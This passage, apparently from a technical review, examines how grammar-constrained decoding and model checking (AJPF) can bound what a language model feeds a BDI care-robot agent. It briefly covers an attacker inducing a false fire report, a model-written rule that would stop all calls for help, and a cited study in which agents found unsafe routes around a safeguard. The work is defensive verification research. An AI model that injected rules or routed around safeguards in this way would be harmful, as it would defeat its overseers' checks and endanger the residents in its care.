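A model without such training gains far more. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) reports tests of LLaMA-33B with only four worked examples in its prompt. Adding a grammar of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations raised F1 from 17.5 to 36.0 and precision from 14.1% to 39.3%. About six in ten of the triplets were still wrong, even though every name was legal. A care robot is closer to this case, since a general-purpose model has not been trained on the predicate names that the robot's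 programmer chose.

Narrower lists worked better when the same researchers tested LLaMA-33B on entity disambiguation, in which the model decides, for example, whether "DC" means direct current or the American capital. Average accuracy over six datasets was 54.1% without a constraint, 68.2% when the grammar allowed any entity in the catalogue, and 80.3% when it allowed only the candidates listed for that mention. The researchers call this last kind an input-dependent grammar. A robot could use one to restrict `person` to the people currently at home, but the model couldn't give the correct answer if the list left that person out.

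### From triples to beliefs

An ontology stores facts as triples, while a BDI agent uses literals. A literal with two arguments, such as `in(alice,kitchen)`, is easy to convert to a triple because it already has a subject and an object. `fallen(alice)` has one argument and becomes the statement that Alice belongs to the class of fallen persons. One of Gatti and colleagues' examples, `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`, has six arguments, so a converter must split it into several triples about the same bid. But an ontology can specify which class the subject and object of each relation must belong to, which supplies the types missing from the AgentSpeak program. Its other axioms could serve as further constraints.

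Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, describe an ontology of mental states with 22 classes and 71 relations, in which a belief can motivate a desire and an intention can fulfil one. They connect it to SEMAS, a platform for rule-based agents whose rules have a trigger, conditions and actions, much like AgentSpeak plans. In their case study, a query fetches triples about Italian academics from a database of about 100,000 triples, and SEMAS asserts facts such as co-authorships as beliefs. The agents' rules then infer which universities it would be advantageous to join, and the system writes the conclusions back as triples. The names match throughout because ordinary code converts between triples and beliefs, with no language model involved.

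In a separate experiment, Zuppiroli and colleagues put the ontology in GPT-4o's prompt and asked the model to find contradictions in everyday to-do lists and to write triples. They ran 13 tests and call the result a proof of feasibility. In two of the nine contradiction tests, the model caught something with the ontology that it missed without it. One of these finds is debatable, because the model counted buying water filters while at work as a contradiction, although people do shop online at work.

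This experiment did not restrict the model's output to the ontology. As a result, one of the printed outputs links an intention to a desire with the relation `fulfills`, which the ontology spells `fulfils`. A program that looked for `fulfils` would miss the link.

An ontology can also cause a mismatch if it contains words that the agent's plans don't use. If it includes `slipped` and the robot's plans mention only `fallen`, a grammar built from the ontology lets the model write `slipped(alice)`, which the robot ignores. The simplest fix is to include only names in the grammar that also occur in the agent's program. Another, described by Zuppiroli and colleagues, is Moreira and colleagues' extension of AgentSpeak, which lets a plan match an event through the ontology as well as through unification. If the ontology defines slipping as a kind of falling, `slipped(alice)` triggers the plan for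 `fallen`.

### Names and numbers that no list contains

Flight prices and visitors' names are open-ended, so the designer can't list them in advance. For numbers, a pattern such as "one to four digits" keeps the output well-formed, but it also allows wrong prices.

Josifoski and colleagues suggest copying names from the input. For certain relations, such as date of birth, they propose that the object could be any stretch of the input text, though they didn't test this. In a grammar, the software could add every stretch of the current sentence to the `person` rule for that sentence only. "Carol is in the kitchen with a sprained ankle" has nine words and therefore 45 stretches of one or more consecutive words. The model can then write Carol's name but can't invent a person whom nobody mentioned. It could still write `in(ankle,kitchen)`, so the designer might allow only capitalised words. The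 software must then convert the name to lower case, because AgentSpeak would read `Carol` as a variable.

Copying fails when the text doesn't contain the required form. A speaker may say "two hundred and fifty-five" where the agent needs 255, or "my sister" where it needs a name. A cruder alternative to copying is to add one constant, such as `visitor`, for everyone not on the list. The robot can then call for help when a visitor falls, but it can't tell two visitors apart.

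### How ChatBDI translates a sentence

ChatBDI uses an extracted vocabulary without a mask. In an example from Gatti and colleagues, a user tells an agent called maria that someone has bid 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on 15 December. ChatBDI first requests maria's literals. These may include an earlier bid, `bid(flight, april, 11, london, madrid, 320)`, which can serve as a template.

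To find the best template, ChatBDI uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. ChatBDI computes one for the sentence and one for each literal, and keeps the literal at the smallest distance:

```
best = none
smallest = threshold
for each literal L that the agent reported:
    d = distance(embedding(sentence), embedding(L))
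    if d < smallest:
        best = L
        smallest = d
if best = none:
    show "Message not understood"
```

The threshold makes it possible to reject a sentence that resembles nothing the agent knows. If a literal passes the threshold, a language model adapts it to the sentence, here by replacing the date, the cities and the price. A language model also classifies the speech act, which decides whether the agent receives a new belief, a question or a goal. In the version that Gatti and colleagues tested, the model writes the content by filling in a JSON template with typed fields.

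Each message carries a single literal, which is a serious limitation for the care robot because the sentence about Alice's fall in the kitchen requires three. If ChatBDI picked `fallen` as the nearest predicate, the robot would receive `fallen(alice)`, which is correct but omits her refusal, and would call for help against her wishes.

### What the tests of ChatBDI measured

Gatti and colleagues tested each step separately on their small local models:

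| Step | Average over models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest literal is the right one | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Speech act is right | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Content is exactly right | 25.2% | 45% |
| Speech act and content are both right | 17.5% | not given |

Gatti and colleagues report 3,435 sentences for the first step and 96,000 items for the second, but the ten domains contain only 229 different sentences. Since 3,435 is exactly 15 times 229, the larger counts presumably come from running the same sentences through many models and settings.

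The content score counts differences in capitals and quotation marks as errors, but it is lenient in two other ways. The scoring masked numbers before comparing outputs, so an output with the wrong price may have counted as exact. The test also gave the model literals with the correct predicate name, as if the embedding step had already succeeded. In use, that step fails about one time in six. If its failures are independent of the other errors, the whole pipeline gets about 14.5% of sentences right (0.829 × 0.175). This average includes the weakest models, so a designer who picked the best model for each step could do better.

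Larger models probably do better, but the available comparison isn't direct. In *Talk2Prolog*, Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on translating English facts and questions into Prolog, the logic language whose notation AgentSpeak resembles, and checked by hand whether the translated facts led to the right answers. GPT-5.2 scored 95% when it received all the sentences at once with a very simple prompt, and between 32% and 74% in the other settings, which gave it one sentence at a time, added grammatical instructions, or both. Seeing all the sentences together may help a model name things consistently, but that can't fully explain the result, because the score also fell when the model saw everything at once with the grammatical instructions. The paper's own translator, which uses grammatical rules and no language model, scored 88%, though it accepts only a restricted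 form of English.

Speech act errors deserve more attention than the table suggests. Gatti and colleagues found that models often misclassified both questions phrased as statements and commands such as "tell me". If someone asks the care robot, "Tell me whether Alice has fallen", and the model classifies this as a statement, the robot adds `fallen(alice)` to its beliefs and calls for help. A vocabulary grammar doesn't prevent this, because `fallen(alice)` is in the vocabulary. The tests covered only statements and two kinds of question, so they don't show how often ChatBDI recognises a request that should give the agent a new goal.

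ChatBDI's test results suggest that it didn't mask the predicate name. Some outputs had the wrong predicate name, which a mask built from the supplied literals would have prevented. Gatti and colleagues also describe their method as prompting with a typed template. *Raise BDI Agents, First Steps* (Gatti, 2026) still describes a language model that completes the best-matching template, and it doesn't mention excluding tokens. ChatBDI's code is public and could include masking that the papers don't mention.

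A mask would have prevented the wrong names and, with a strict enough grammar, the wrong capitals and quotation marks. It is hard to estimate how much that would raise the 25.2%, because Gatti and colleagues don't count the errors by type. Incorrect outputs differed from the right answer by an average of 15 characters, or more if the reported mean includes the exact matches, so many of them must have contained more than a misplaced capital.

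### Other systems, and a missing combination

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2025) knew of only one other system that joined Jason to a language model when they first outlined *ChatBDI*. Frering, Steinbauer-Wagner and Holzinger had connected Jason to GPT-4o so that people could give a robot spoken-style commands. According to Gatti and colleagues, that system uses a domain-specific prompt to translate sentences into a single command, `goto(X,Y)`, and its code isn't public. With only one predicate, the model has little chance of getting the name wrong, and can go wrong mainly in the two arguments. ChatBDI accepts any literal in the agent's program, which makes it more widely useful but gives the model many more ways to fail.

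Some recent BDI designs have no fixed vocabulary. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) let a language model write the beliefs, goals and plans while the agent runs, so there are no plans from which to extract a vocabulary before deployment. When asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to reach the Moon, the agent writes a plan that retrieves a `numerator` and a `denominator` and divides them. The system checks a step by looking for a belief with the expected name, such as `final_answer`, which can detect a missing answer but not a wrong one. The agent correctly answered 9.4% of 53 questions from a benchmark for AI assistants in a single pass. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to unreliable web search and poor use of tools.

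Apparently no published system both masks a language model's output to a BDI agent's vocabulary and model-checks the agent. Gatti and colleagues discuss related systems but describe none as doing both. This is weak evidence, because research on constrained decoding and research on agent verification appear in largely separate places, so a system that combined them could be easy to overlook. If none exists, there are no test results for the combination, and the case for it has to rest on what each part guarantees separately.

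## Which obstacles to verification does a fixed vocabulary remove?

A model checker can examine every run of a BDI agent only if someone can list the inputs the agent may receive. For sensors and ordinary programs, an engineer can usually read this list off the code. A language model has no code that shows its possible outputs in this way, and without constraints it can produce almost any string of tokens. A vocabulary grammar provides the list by defining which outputs the model can produce.

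### How AJPF checks a GWENDOLEN agent

AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a tool that runs a Java program on its own virtual machine. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, the virtual machine saves a backtrack point, follows one continuation, and later returns for the others. The interpreter for GWENDOLEN, the BDI language that Muller and Dennis described, is a Java program, so AJPF can run any GWENDOLEN agent in this way. The care robot's four plans need only small changes of notation, with B for "believes" and a tilde for "not":

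```
+fallen(P)       : { ~B refuses_help(P) } <- call_help(P);
-refuses_help(P) : { B fallen(P) }        <- call_help(P);
+fire(R)         : { B in(P,R) }          <- evacuate(P);
+in(P,R)         : { B fire(R) }          <- evacuate(P);
```

AJPF's property language combines statements about the agent with the operators of temporal logic, such as "always" and "eventually". For a literal or action f, the basic statements are:

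| Statement | Holds when |
|---|---|
| B f | the agent believes f |
| G f | the agent has the goal f |
| I f | the agent has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
| A f | f is the last action the agent took |
| P(f) | f is true in the simulated environment |

The language has no quantifiers, so a property about every resident has to mention Alice and Bob separately.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* explains why most useful properties concern the agent's beliefs and choices. An engineer who wanted to prove that a robot never causes an accident would have to model the physical world, and the proof would depend on assumptions implicit in the model's code. Proving that the robot never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe requires only the agent program and the list of inputs.

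The checker still has to feed the agent those inputs. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, illustrates this with a robot that has two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is a path. The robot can hold either belief, both or neither, so there are four possible inputs, and the checker considers what the robot does under each.

The satellites in *Practical Verification* needed a longer list of possible inputs. The engineers found the possible beliefs, such as `broken(x)` for a failed thruster, by reading the code of the component that turned sensor data into beliefs. They found the possible messages between satellites in the code of the agents that sent them. A simulated environment then picked inputs with a random number generator, and AJPF explored every value the generator could return. The method could not cover corrupted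 messages or unknown senders, because neither appears in the code. But it found faults that simulation and physical tests had missed, and the engineers had to add plans for cases such as a thruster that reports a successful repair and then reports that it is broken again.

### What the checker proved about ethical choices

The closest precedent for the hybrid care robot is an aircraft agent that relied on an unverified planner. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, showed that such an agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The same four authors had set out the design in an earlier paper. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describe an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The agent's own plans no longer work, so it asks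 an external planner for new routes. The planner returns three and labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate:

| Route | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft, airport hardware |
| Turn right | own aircraft, people |
| Continue straight on | a manned aircraft |

A policy ranks the concerns from least to most serious: damage to the aircraft itself, damage to airport hardware, a collision with people, and a collision with a manned aircraft. The agent compares the most serious concern that each route violates and turns left. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the checker established that if the agent selected a plan that violated a principle, all the other available plans were worse.

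Dennis lists three ways her group generated inputs for the aircraft. In one check, the plans had no names and the environment generated every combination of violated concerns, to confirm that the agent always made the least unethical choice. Another check fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in. The third check varied whether each plan succeeded.

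The check with nameless plans comes closest to what the care robot needs. With four concerns, a plan can carry any of 16 sets of labels, so three plans allow 4,096 combinations. A proof that covers all of them doesn't depend on the planner labelling its routes correctly, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If the planner overlooks the person to the right of the runway, turning right appears to endanger only the aircraft, and the agent turns right. The theorem still holds because the agent chose the most ethical plan according to its beliefs.

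The theorem also takes the policy as given. One program listing in *Ethical Choice* shows the four ranks in reverse order, probably by mistake, since the text and the reported choice use the opposite order. Under the paper's definition, an agent with the printed ranks would drive straight at the manned aircraft, and a checker could still prove that it obeyed its policy. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders for their values does not guarantee correct behaviour. In her slides, Dennis gives the example of a smart home whose values and rules kept it from evacuating people, and she recommends separate checks for safety requirements that take priority.

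### What a vocabulary grammar rules out

In the hybrid care robot, a language model takes the planner's place. The planner labelled its plans from a fixed list, but a language model that writes freely can return any text. This creates several obstacles to a proof, some more serious than others.

Without constrained decoding, a language model can produce output that doesn't parse, such as `fallen(alice` or a sentence of sympathy. A proof in AJPF doesn't cover how the parser handles such output, because AJPF's environment supplies the agent with complete literals. The parser might crash, guess the missing bracket, or pass on half a message. When the grammar constrains decoding, every complete output parses, and the receiving program can discard incomplete ones.

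Unknown predicates pose a limited threat to a safety proof. If no plan or rule mentions `has_fallen`, the robot makes the same choices after receiving `has_fallen(alice)` as it would have made without the message. It may therefore fail to help Alice, but the message can't lead it to take an action that the checker has not examined.

This reasoning fails if a plan accepts any content. One of the rescue robots in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* has a plan that adds the content of any message from its partner to its own beliefs. It also uses the belief `have(human)` to record that it has lifted someone out of the rubble. A message containing `have(human)` could lead it to conclude that the person is free when it has not lifted anyone. The partner robot never sends such a message, but a language model might. The model's vocabulary should leave out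 beliefs the agent keeps for its own bookkeeping, even though they appear in its plans and an automatic extractor would collect them.

A wrong number of arguments has the same effect as an unknown name. A wrong type is worse, because a literal such as `fallen(kitchen)` still triggers a plan. If the checker's environment sent only correctly typed literals, the checker has not examined the resulting run. Typed constants in the grammar therefore matter more for verification than argument counts.

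The most damaging output is one that changes the program. BDI languages let a belief base contain rules as well as facts, and Jason agents can send each other plans. Suppose the receiving program parsed the model's output as source code, and the model wrote:

```
refuses_help(P) :- fallen(P).
```

This rule makes the robot believe that everyone who has fallen refuses help, so it never calls for help. A new plan could instead make it call for help whenever somebody enters a room. Stringer and colleagues assume that engineers must verify an agent again after its plans change, but nobody can do that each time a resident speaks. A grammar that generates only variable-free literals prevents the model from writing rules or plans. The message type must be restricted too. Ordinary code should mark the content as a "tell" message, or, if the model picks the type as in ChatBDI, the grammar should list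 the permitted types and exclude "tellHow".

The remaining obstacle is the size of the input space. A checker can't try infinitely many strings, and even the robot's grammar permits infinitely many messages if a message can repeat literals without limit. Limiting each message to at most ten literals reduces the number to 11,111,111,111, counting every order and repetition. If the receiving program also removes duplicates and sorts the literals into a fixed order, messages differ only in which literals they contain, which leaves 1,024 messages, including the empty one.

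### The containment argument

With a fixed list of predicates, an engineer can prove properties of the robot without knowing anything about the language model inside it. The proof uses an open environment, which is a model of the outside world that may, at each step, send the agent any message the grammar permits or send nothing.

Take any run of the real robot, in which a real language model translates real sentences. At each step, the robot received either nothing or a message that the grammar permits. The open environment could have sent the same thing at the same step. The symbolic core responds to the message and not to how it came about, so the checked system has a run with exactly the same beliefs, intentions and actions. Therefore:

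```
runs(agent + language model)  ⊆  runs(agent + open environment)
```

A property that holds in every run on the right also holds in every run on the left, whatever the model writes.

For example, an engineer might want to prove that the robot never calls for help for Alice before believing she has fallen. Of its four plans, the two that call for help both require that belief, so no sequence of legal messages can violate the property. The proof still holds if the engineer changes the prompt or replaces the language model, because neither is part of it. It also covers an attacker who gets the model to report a fire, since the open environment can send that message too. The robot may evacuate people on a false report, but it can only do what the checked program would do after the same message.

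Engineers already use this kind of division elsewhere in robotics. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each component of a robot a contract and uses AJPF to check that a GWENDOLEN agent meets its own. A language model's contract would be weak, since it requires only that every message belong to the grammar, but constrained decoding means the model can meet it every time.

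### The conditions

The argument depends on several conditions, and a gap in any of them can put the real robot in a run that the checker never explored:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The list of constants is finite | Visitors' names allow infinitely many messages |
| Messages and the backlog of unhandled events have a maximum size | The checker keeps finding new states and never finishes |
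| The environment also sends every input from other sources | A smoke detector reports a fire, but only the model's messages were in the check |
| Messages can arrive at any step | A refusal arrives between a choice and the action |
| The grammar engine enforces the whole grammar | The engine ignores part of a schema and lets `fallen(kitchen)` through |
| The property covers all runs | "It is possible that the robot calls for help" holds in the check, but the real model never reports a fall |
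| The property concerns beliefs and actions | "Nobody who has fallen lies there unaided" depends on the world |

An open-ended list of constants doesn't always rule out a proof. An algorithm named the plans that the satellites received, so the engineers couldn't list the names. But the agent passed each name on without examining it, so the engineers used a single placeholder in the check. Similarly, none of the care robot's rules tests whether P is Alice. One constant called `visitor` might therefore stand in for any stranger, although the engineer would have to justify that step separately.

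The care robot's other sources of input, which are easy to forget, include sensors, feedback from the robot's own actions, and any code that withdraws beliefs. The current grammar can only add beliefs, so another component must withdraw a refusal when Alice changes her mind, and the environment must also withdraw it at every step where that component could. The satellite engineers selected the inputs by hand and suggested automating the selection so that nobody overlooks one.

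Timing can break a property that looks obvious. An engineer may want to prove that the robot never calls for help for someone it believes refuses help. Rule 1 does not guarantee this, because the robot tests the context when it chooses the plan and may act later. Suppose Alice and Bob have both fallen, and the robot has decided to call for both. While calling for Bob, it comes to believe that Alice refuses help, but it then calls for her anyway. The programmer can have the robot test the belief again in the same step as the call, or settle for proving that the robot did not believe the person refused help when it chose the plan.

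The satellite checks allowed inputs to change only when the agent acted, a simplification that treats reasoning as taking no time. This reduces the number of states and would still reveal the fault with Alice and Bob, because the robot has just acted by making a call. It would miss a refusal that arrives after the robot has chosen a plan for Alice but before it takes any action. A language model can deliver a message at any moment, so the care robot's proof should not rely on this simplification.

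### Counting the care robot's states

The robot's vocabulary has ten variable-free literals (ground atoms). Each is either in the belief base or not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible belief sets.

Many of these belief sets make no sense, such as those that place Alice in both rooms. If each person must be in exactly one room, each has two possible locations, and the other six literals (two each for `fallen`, `fire` and `refuses_help`) remain free. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2^6 = 256 sets, a quarter of the original number.

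The smaller count is sound only if something enforces the requirement at run time. The vocabulary grammar doesn't, because it permits a message that places Alice in both the kitchen and the bedroom. Even if every message named a single room, Alice could walk from one to the other, and the robot would add her new location without dropping the old one. The real robot would then have one of the 768 belief sets the checker skipped, and the containment argument would no longer apply. Code that deletes a person's old location whenever a new one arrives would prevent this. The designer also has to decide what the robot believes before anyone has told it where Alice is. If it can have no belief about a person's location, the requirement becomes at most one room per person instead of exactly one, which gives 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 belief sets.

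The same question arises with sensors. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* checks a cruise-control agent, including the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. The paper notes that it is debatable whether this case is unrealistic, since a faulty sensor might report it. The reason to check such cases is stronger with a language model, because contradictory output is a familiar mistake. An engineer who can't enforce exclusivity should check all 1,024 belief sets.

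*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2016) describes the state of a BDI agent as its current beliefs together with its current events and its position in each plan, and shows that the number of states is finite if the numbers of predicates and plans are finite. The construction allows as many sets of events as sets of beliefs, so the care robot has up to 1,024 × 1,024 combinations of beliefs and events, about a million, before counting positions in plans. Most of them are probably unreachable, and a checker visits only reachable states.

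Published run times give a rough idea of how long verification takes. For a satellite with two possible inputs besides silence, AJPF generated 33 states in 10 seconds. When the engineers allowed eight inputs, including the failure of any of three thrusters, it generated 16,609 states and took 1 hour and 19 minutes on a laptop of the time. Eight inputs allow only 256 combinations, so most of the states came from the agent's own reasoning and from the property under test. The care robot has ten inputs but much simpler plans, so such a tool should be able to verify it.

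Exhaustive checking would not be feasible for a large care home. With 50 residents and 30 rooms, the same four predicates give 1,630 ground atoms, and the number of possible belief sets has 491 digits. The engineer would have to check a small home and argue separately that adding residents makes no difference, or reduce the number of atoms the robot can have beliefs about. A fixed vocabulary makes exhaustive checking possible in principle, but it is practical only when the vocabulary produces few ground atoms.

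### A validator supports the same proof

The containment argument requires only that every message the agent receives belongs to the grammar. A validator that discards illegal output after generation ensures this as well as a mask does. When the validator discards a message, the agent receives nothing, a case the open environment already includes. Every safety property that the checker proved for the masked system therefore also holds for the validated one.

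The validator is arguably a better basis for proof than the grammar engine. Grammar engines are large programs, and several have let invalid objects through in tests. A validator for the care robot can split a message at its separators and compare each literal with a list of ten, in a few lines of code that an engineer can inspect in minutes. If the validator sits between the language model and the agent, the safety proof depends on that code and not on the engine.

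Masking mainly helps by producing a usable message. If an unconstrained model fails on every retry, the robot gets no report of the fall. It stays safe in the checker's sense, as it would with the language model switched off. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents that plan with language models, describes a similar gap between safety and usefulness. In one study, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of agents that choose their own actions, so it doesn't predict how a care robot would perform, but it shows why engineers should measure completed tasks as well as blocked errors.

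Masking removes the information that a rejection would provide. Suppose Alice is choking, and the vocabulary has no word for it. An unconstrained model might write `choking(alice)`, which the validator would reject. The robot could then ask a person to look, and the engineer could find the missing predicate in the log. Under the mask, the model writes "none" or the nearest legal literal, and nothing distinguishes the message from any other. The designer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by letting the model write freely once, recording any rejection, and using the mask for the retry.

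The validator should accept or reject a message as a whole, just as the receiving program should discard a truncated message. If the validator removed only the illegal literal `declines_help(alice)` from `fallen(alice),declines_help(alice)`, the proof would not rule out the unwanted call, because `fallen(alice)` alone is a legal message and the robot correctly responds to it by making the call.

### Why "eventually" needs assumptions about the model

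Containment also applies to "eventually" properties, since they range over all runs, but many of them fail in the open environment. For example, an engineer might want to prove that if Alice falls, the robot eventually believes `fallen(alice)`. The environment may return "none" for every sentence, and in that run the robot never believes it. A language model could produce the same run while following the grammar.

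Properties that begin with a belief work better, but they need careful wording. Even with the plan for a withdrawn refusal, the robot doesn't always call for help when it believes that Alice has fallen and has no belief that she refuses help. If it is busy with another event, her refusal may arrive before it handles the fall, and it then rightly makes no call. The property can allow for this by requiring that after each new report that Alice has fallen, the robot eventually calls for help or believes that she refuses it. The engineer must also make sure that the robot can't postpone handling the report forever as new events arrive. The rescue robots have a similar property, in which a robot that believes it has found a trapped person eventually believes the person is free or intends to free them.

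To get from a fall to a call, the engineer has to add assumptions about the language model. In the satellite example, the engineers assumed that a request for a plan eventually produces one, and that carrying out the plan eventually leads the agent to believe it is in position. With both assumptions written into the theorem, AJPF proved that the satellite eventually believes it is maintaining its position. The care robot needs two assumptions of its own:

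- Whenever someone reports that Alice has fallen, the language model eventually outputs `fallen(alice)`.
- The language model outputs `refuses_help(alice)` only if she has refused help.

Without the second assumption, a mistranslation could leave her on the floor even though the theorem remained true. Neither assumption follows from the grammar. Masking supports only the much weaker assumption that each sentence leads to some legal message within a limited time.

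Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, faced a similar problem with a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. As Dennis summarises it, the result was that the person stays safe provided the robot can always find a safe path to them when it believes they are in danger. The group also used the probabilistic model checker PRISM to calculate how likely the person was to fall in.

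An engineer could do the same for the care robot and calculate the chance that a fall leads to a call. But the calculation needs a probability for each input, which Izzo and colleagues assume is known. For a language model, these probabilities depend on how people phrase things, so an error rate measured on one set of sentences may be wrong for the residents of a particular home.

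## Which errors survive when every output is well formed?

If Alice falls and the language model writes `fallen(bob)`, the message is legal, so the mask permits it and the validator accepts it. The robot then calls for help for Bob, as its rules require. The open environment used in model checking can send the same message, so the model checker has already covered this run, and the run violates none of the properties the engineer proved.

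### Why a fixed grammar can't decide whether an output is faithful

A grammar tests an output without reference to the input, while faithfulness is a relation between the two. Take two sentences that need different outputs, such as "Alice has fallen" and "Bob has fallen". The grammar has to accept both `fallen(alice)` and `fallen(bob)`, or the robot could never learn of one of the falls. But it then accepts either literal after either sentence. In general, if G is the set of outputs the grammar accepts:

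```
y1 is in G and is faithful to input x1
y2 is in G and is faithful to input x2, but not to x1
so G accepts y2, an unfaithful output, when the input is x1
```

The designer could prevent this by removing y2 from the grammar, but then the model could no longer report x2. A fixed grammar can therefore safely exclude only outputs that would be wrong for every input, such as `fallen(kitchen)` or a message that places Alice in two rooms at once.

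The care robot's grammar allows 1,024 different messages, ignoring order and repetition, but only one is faithful to "Alice slipped in the kitchen but says she's fine and wants nobody called". A quarter of the messages (256) contain `fallen(alice)` without `refuses_help(alice)`, and each of these would make the robot call for help against her wishes.

This argument shows that such errors are possible. Only tests can show how common they are, because a better model makes fewer of them under the same grammar. The argument also assumes that the grammar stays the same for every input. A program could rewrite the grammar for each sentence and leave out `bob` when nobody has mentioned him, but it would have to interpret the sentence first and could make mistakes of its own.

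### What can be wrong with a legal message

Eight kinds of error can reach the care robot in a well-formed message:

| Error | What someone says | What the model writes | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | "Bob has gone down to the kitchen" | fallen(bob) | Calls for help for a man who is walking |
| Wrong person | "Alice says Bob has fallen" | fallen(alice) | Calls for help for Alice and leaves Bob on the floor |
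| Reversed polarity | "Alice fell and wouldn't say no to a hand" | fallen(alice), refuses_help(alice) | Calls nobody |
| Invented fact | "Alice has fallen" (she is in the kitchen) | fallen(alice), in(alice,bedroom) | Calls for help, but won't evacuate her if the kitchen burns |
| Omitted fact | "Alice slipped in the kitchen but wants nobody called" | in(alice,kitchen), fallen(alice) | Calls for help against her wishes |
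| Report mistaken for a request | "Bob is in the bedroom" | in(bob,bedroom), as a goal | Takes Bob to the bedroom, if it has a plan for that |
| Outdated fact | "Alice fell last winter" | fallen(alice) | Calls for help months too late |
| No suitable predicate | "Alice is choking" | none | Does nothing |

Some of these errors depend on the designer's choices. The model can mistake a report for a request only if it also picks the message type, as in ChatBDI, whose models often picked the wrong one. If ordinary code marks every message as a "tell", the agent can instead treat a request as a report. "Please take Bob to the bedroom" then gives the robot the belief that Bob is already there.

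The grammar has no negated literals, so the only polarity error the model can make is to assert something the input denies. For example, it can write `fire(kitchen)` for "There's no fire in the kitchen", which should produce "none". Adding negated literals would let the model report that the fire is out, but it could then also deny a real fire. The robot also treats outdated facts as current, because none of the four predicates has an argument for time.

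In the last row, the model has made no mistake, because the vocabulary has no predicate for choking. If the model wrote `fallen(alice)` instead, the translation would be unfaithful, but Alice would get help. An engineer who scored the robot only on its actions would count that mistranslation as a success, and might not notice the missing predicate until someone choked and the robot did nothing.

It is possible to work out how often a single wrong literal changes what the robot does. Rule 1 depends on whether a person has fallen and whether they refuse help, which gives four situations. In each one, the model can get either fact wrong, so there are eight possible single errors. Four of them change whether the robot calls for help:

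| True situation | Wrong about the fall | Wrong about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen, accepts help | No call, though one is needed | No call, though one is needed |
| Fallen, refuses help | No change | Unwanted call |
| Not fallen, accepts help | Needless call | No change |
| Not fallen, refuses help | No change | No change |

The four errors marked "No change" can still matter later because the beliefs persist. If Alice is sitting safely in the kitchen when the model records a refusal she never made, the error has no effect that day, but if she falls a week later, the robot leaves her on the floor. By then, the sentence that caused the error may be hard to trace.

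### An omitted refusal, step by step

Suppose the model correctly translates the first half of the sentence about Alice and then stops. After `fallen(alice)`, the mask allows both a comma and the end marker, and the model picks the end marker. The rest follows from the robot's program:

```
message         in(alice,kitchen), fallen(alice)
validator       both literals are on the list, so it accepts the message
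belief base     in(alice,kitchen), fallen(alice)
event           +fallen(alice)
relevant plan   rule 1, with P = alice
context         not refuses_help(alice)
                holds, because the belief base contains no refusal
action          call_help(alice)
```

Under negation as failure, the missing literal has the same effect as a statement that Alice accepts help, so the robot calls even though she asked it not to.

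Every property that the engineer proved still holds. The robot believed that Alice had fallen before it called for help, and when it chose the plan, it did not believe that she had refused help. It responded to a new report of a fall by calling for help, as the "eventually" property requires. This run would be correct if the sentence had been "Alice slipped in the kitchen". Both sentences produce the same beliefs, so no rule inside the agent can distinguish them.

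An engineer could instead use AJPF's P(f) to state the property about the simulated world, requiring that the robot never call for help for Alice while P(refuses_help(alice)) holds. To check this, the simulated environment would have to record Alice's real wishes separately from the messages it sends. The checker would then return the run above as a counterexample. Only a plan that stopped the robot from ever calling for help for Alice could repair the program, because the agent lacks information about her real wishes.

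Changing the default would shift the harm of an omission from people who refuse help to people who would accept it. If rule 1 required an explicit `accepts_help(alice)`, a dropped literal would leave Alice on the floor even if she were willing to be helped. For a care robot that is probably worse than an unwanted call, so the designer has good reason to keep the current rule.

### How much correctness improves when validity does

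Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, measured both on the same outputs. They tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on FOLIO, a collection of expert-written reasoning problems. Each of the 204 test problems gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model translates them into first-order logic, which combines predicates with connectives such as "and" and quantifiers such as "for all". The theorem prover Prover9 then checks whether the conclusion follows.

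The researchers counted an output as executable if Prover9 could run it, and as correct if Prover9's answer matched the known one. These are the results for four of the models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Each cell gives the figure without the grammar and then with it, and the last column is the difference between the other two:

| Model | Executable | Correct | Executable but wrong |
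|---|---|---|---|
| gemma2-27b | 67% → 94% | 40% → 50% | 27% → 44% |
| gemma2-9b | 41% → 90% | 23% → 51% | 18% → 39% |
| qwen2.5-14b | 30% → 71% | 18% → 29% | 12% → 42% |
| llama3.1-8b | 9% → 78% | 5% → 28% | 4% → 50% |

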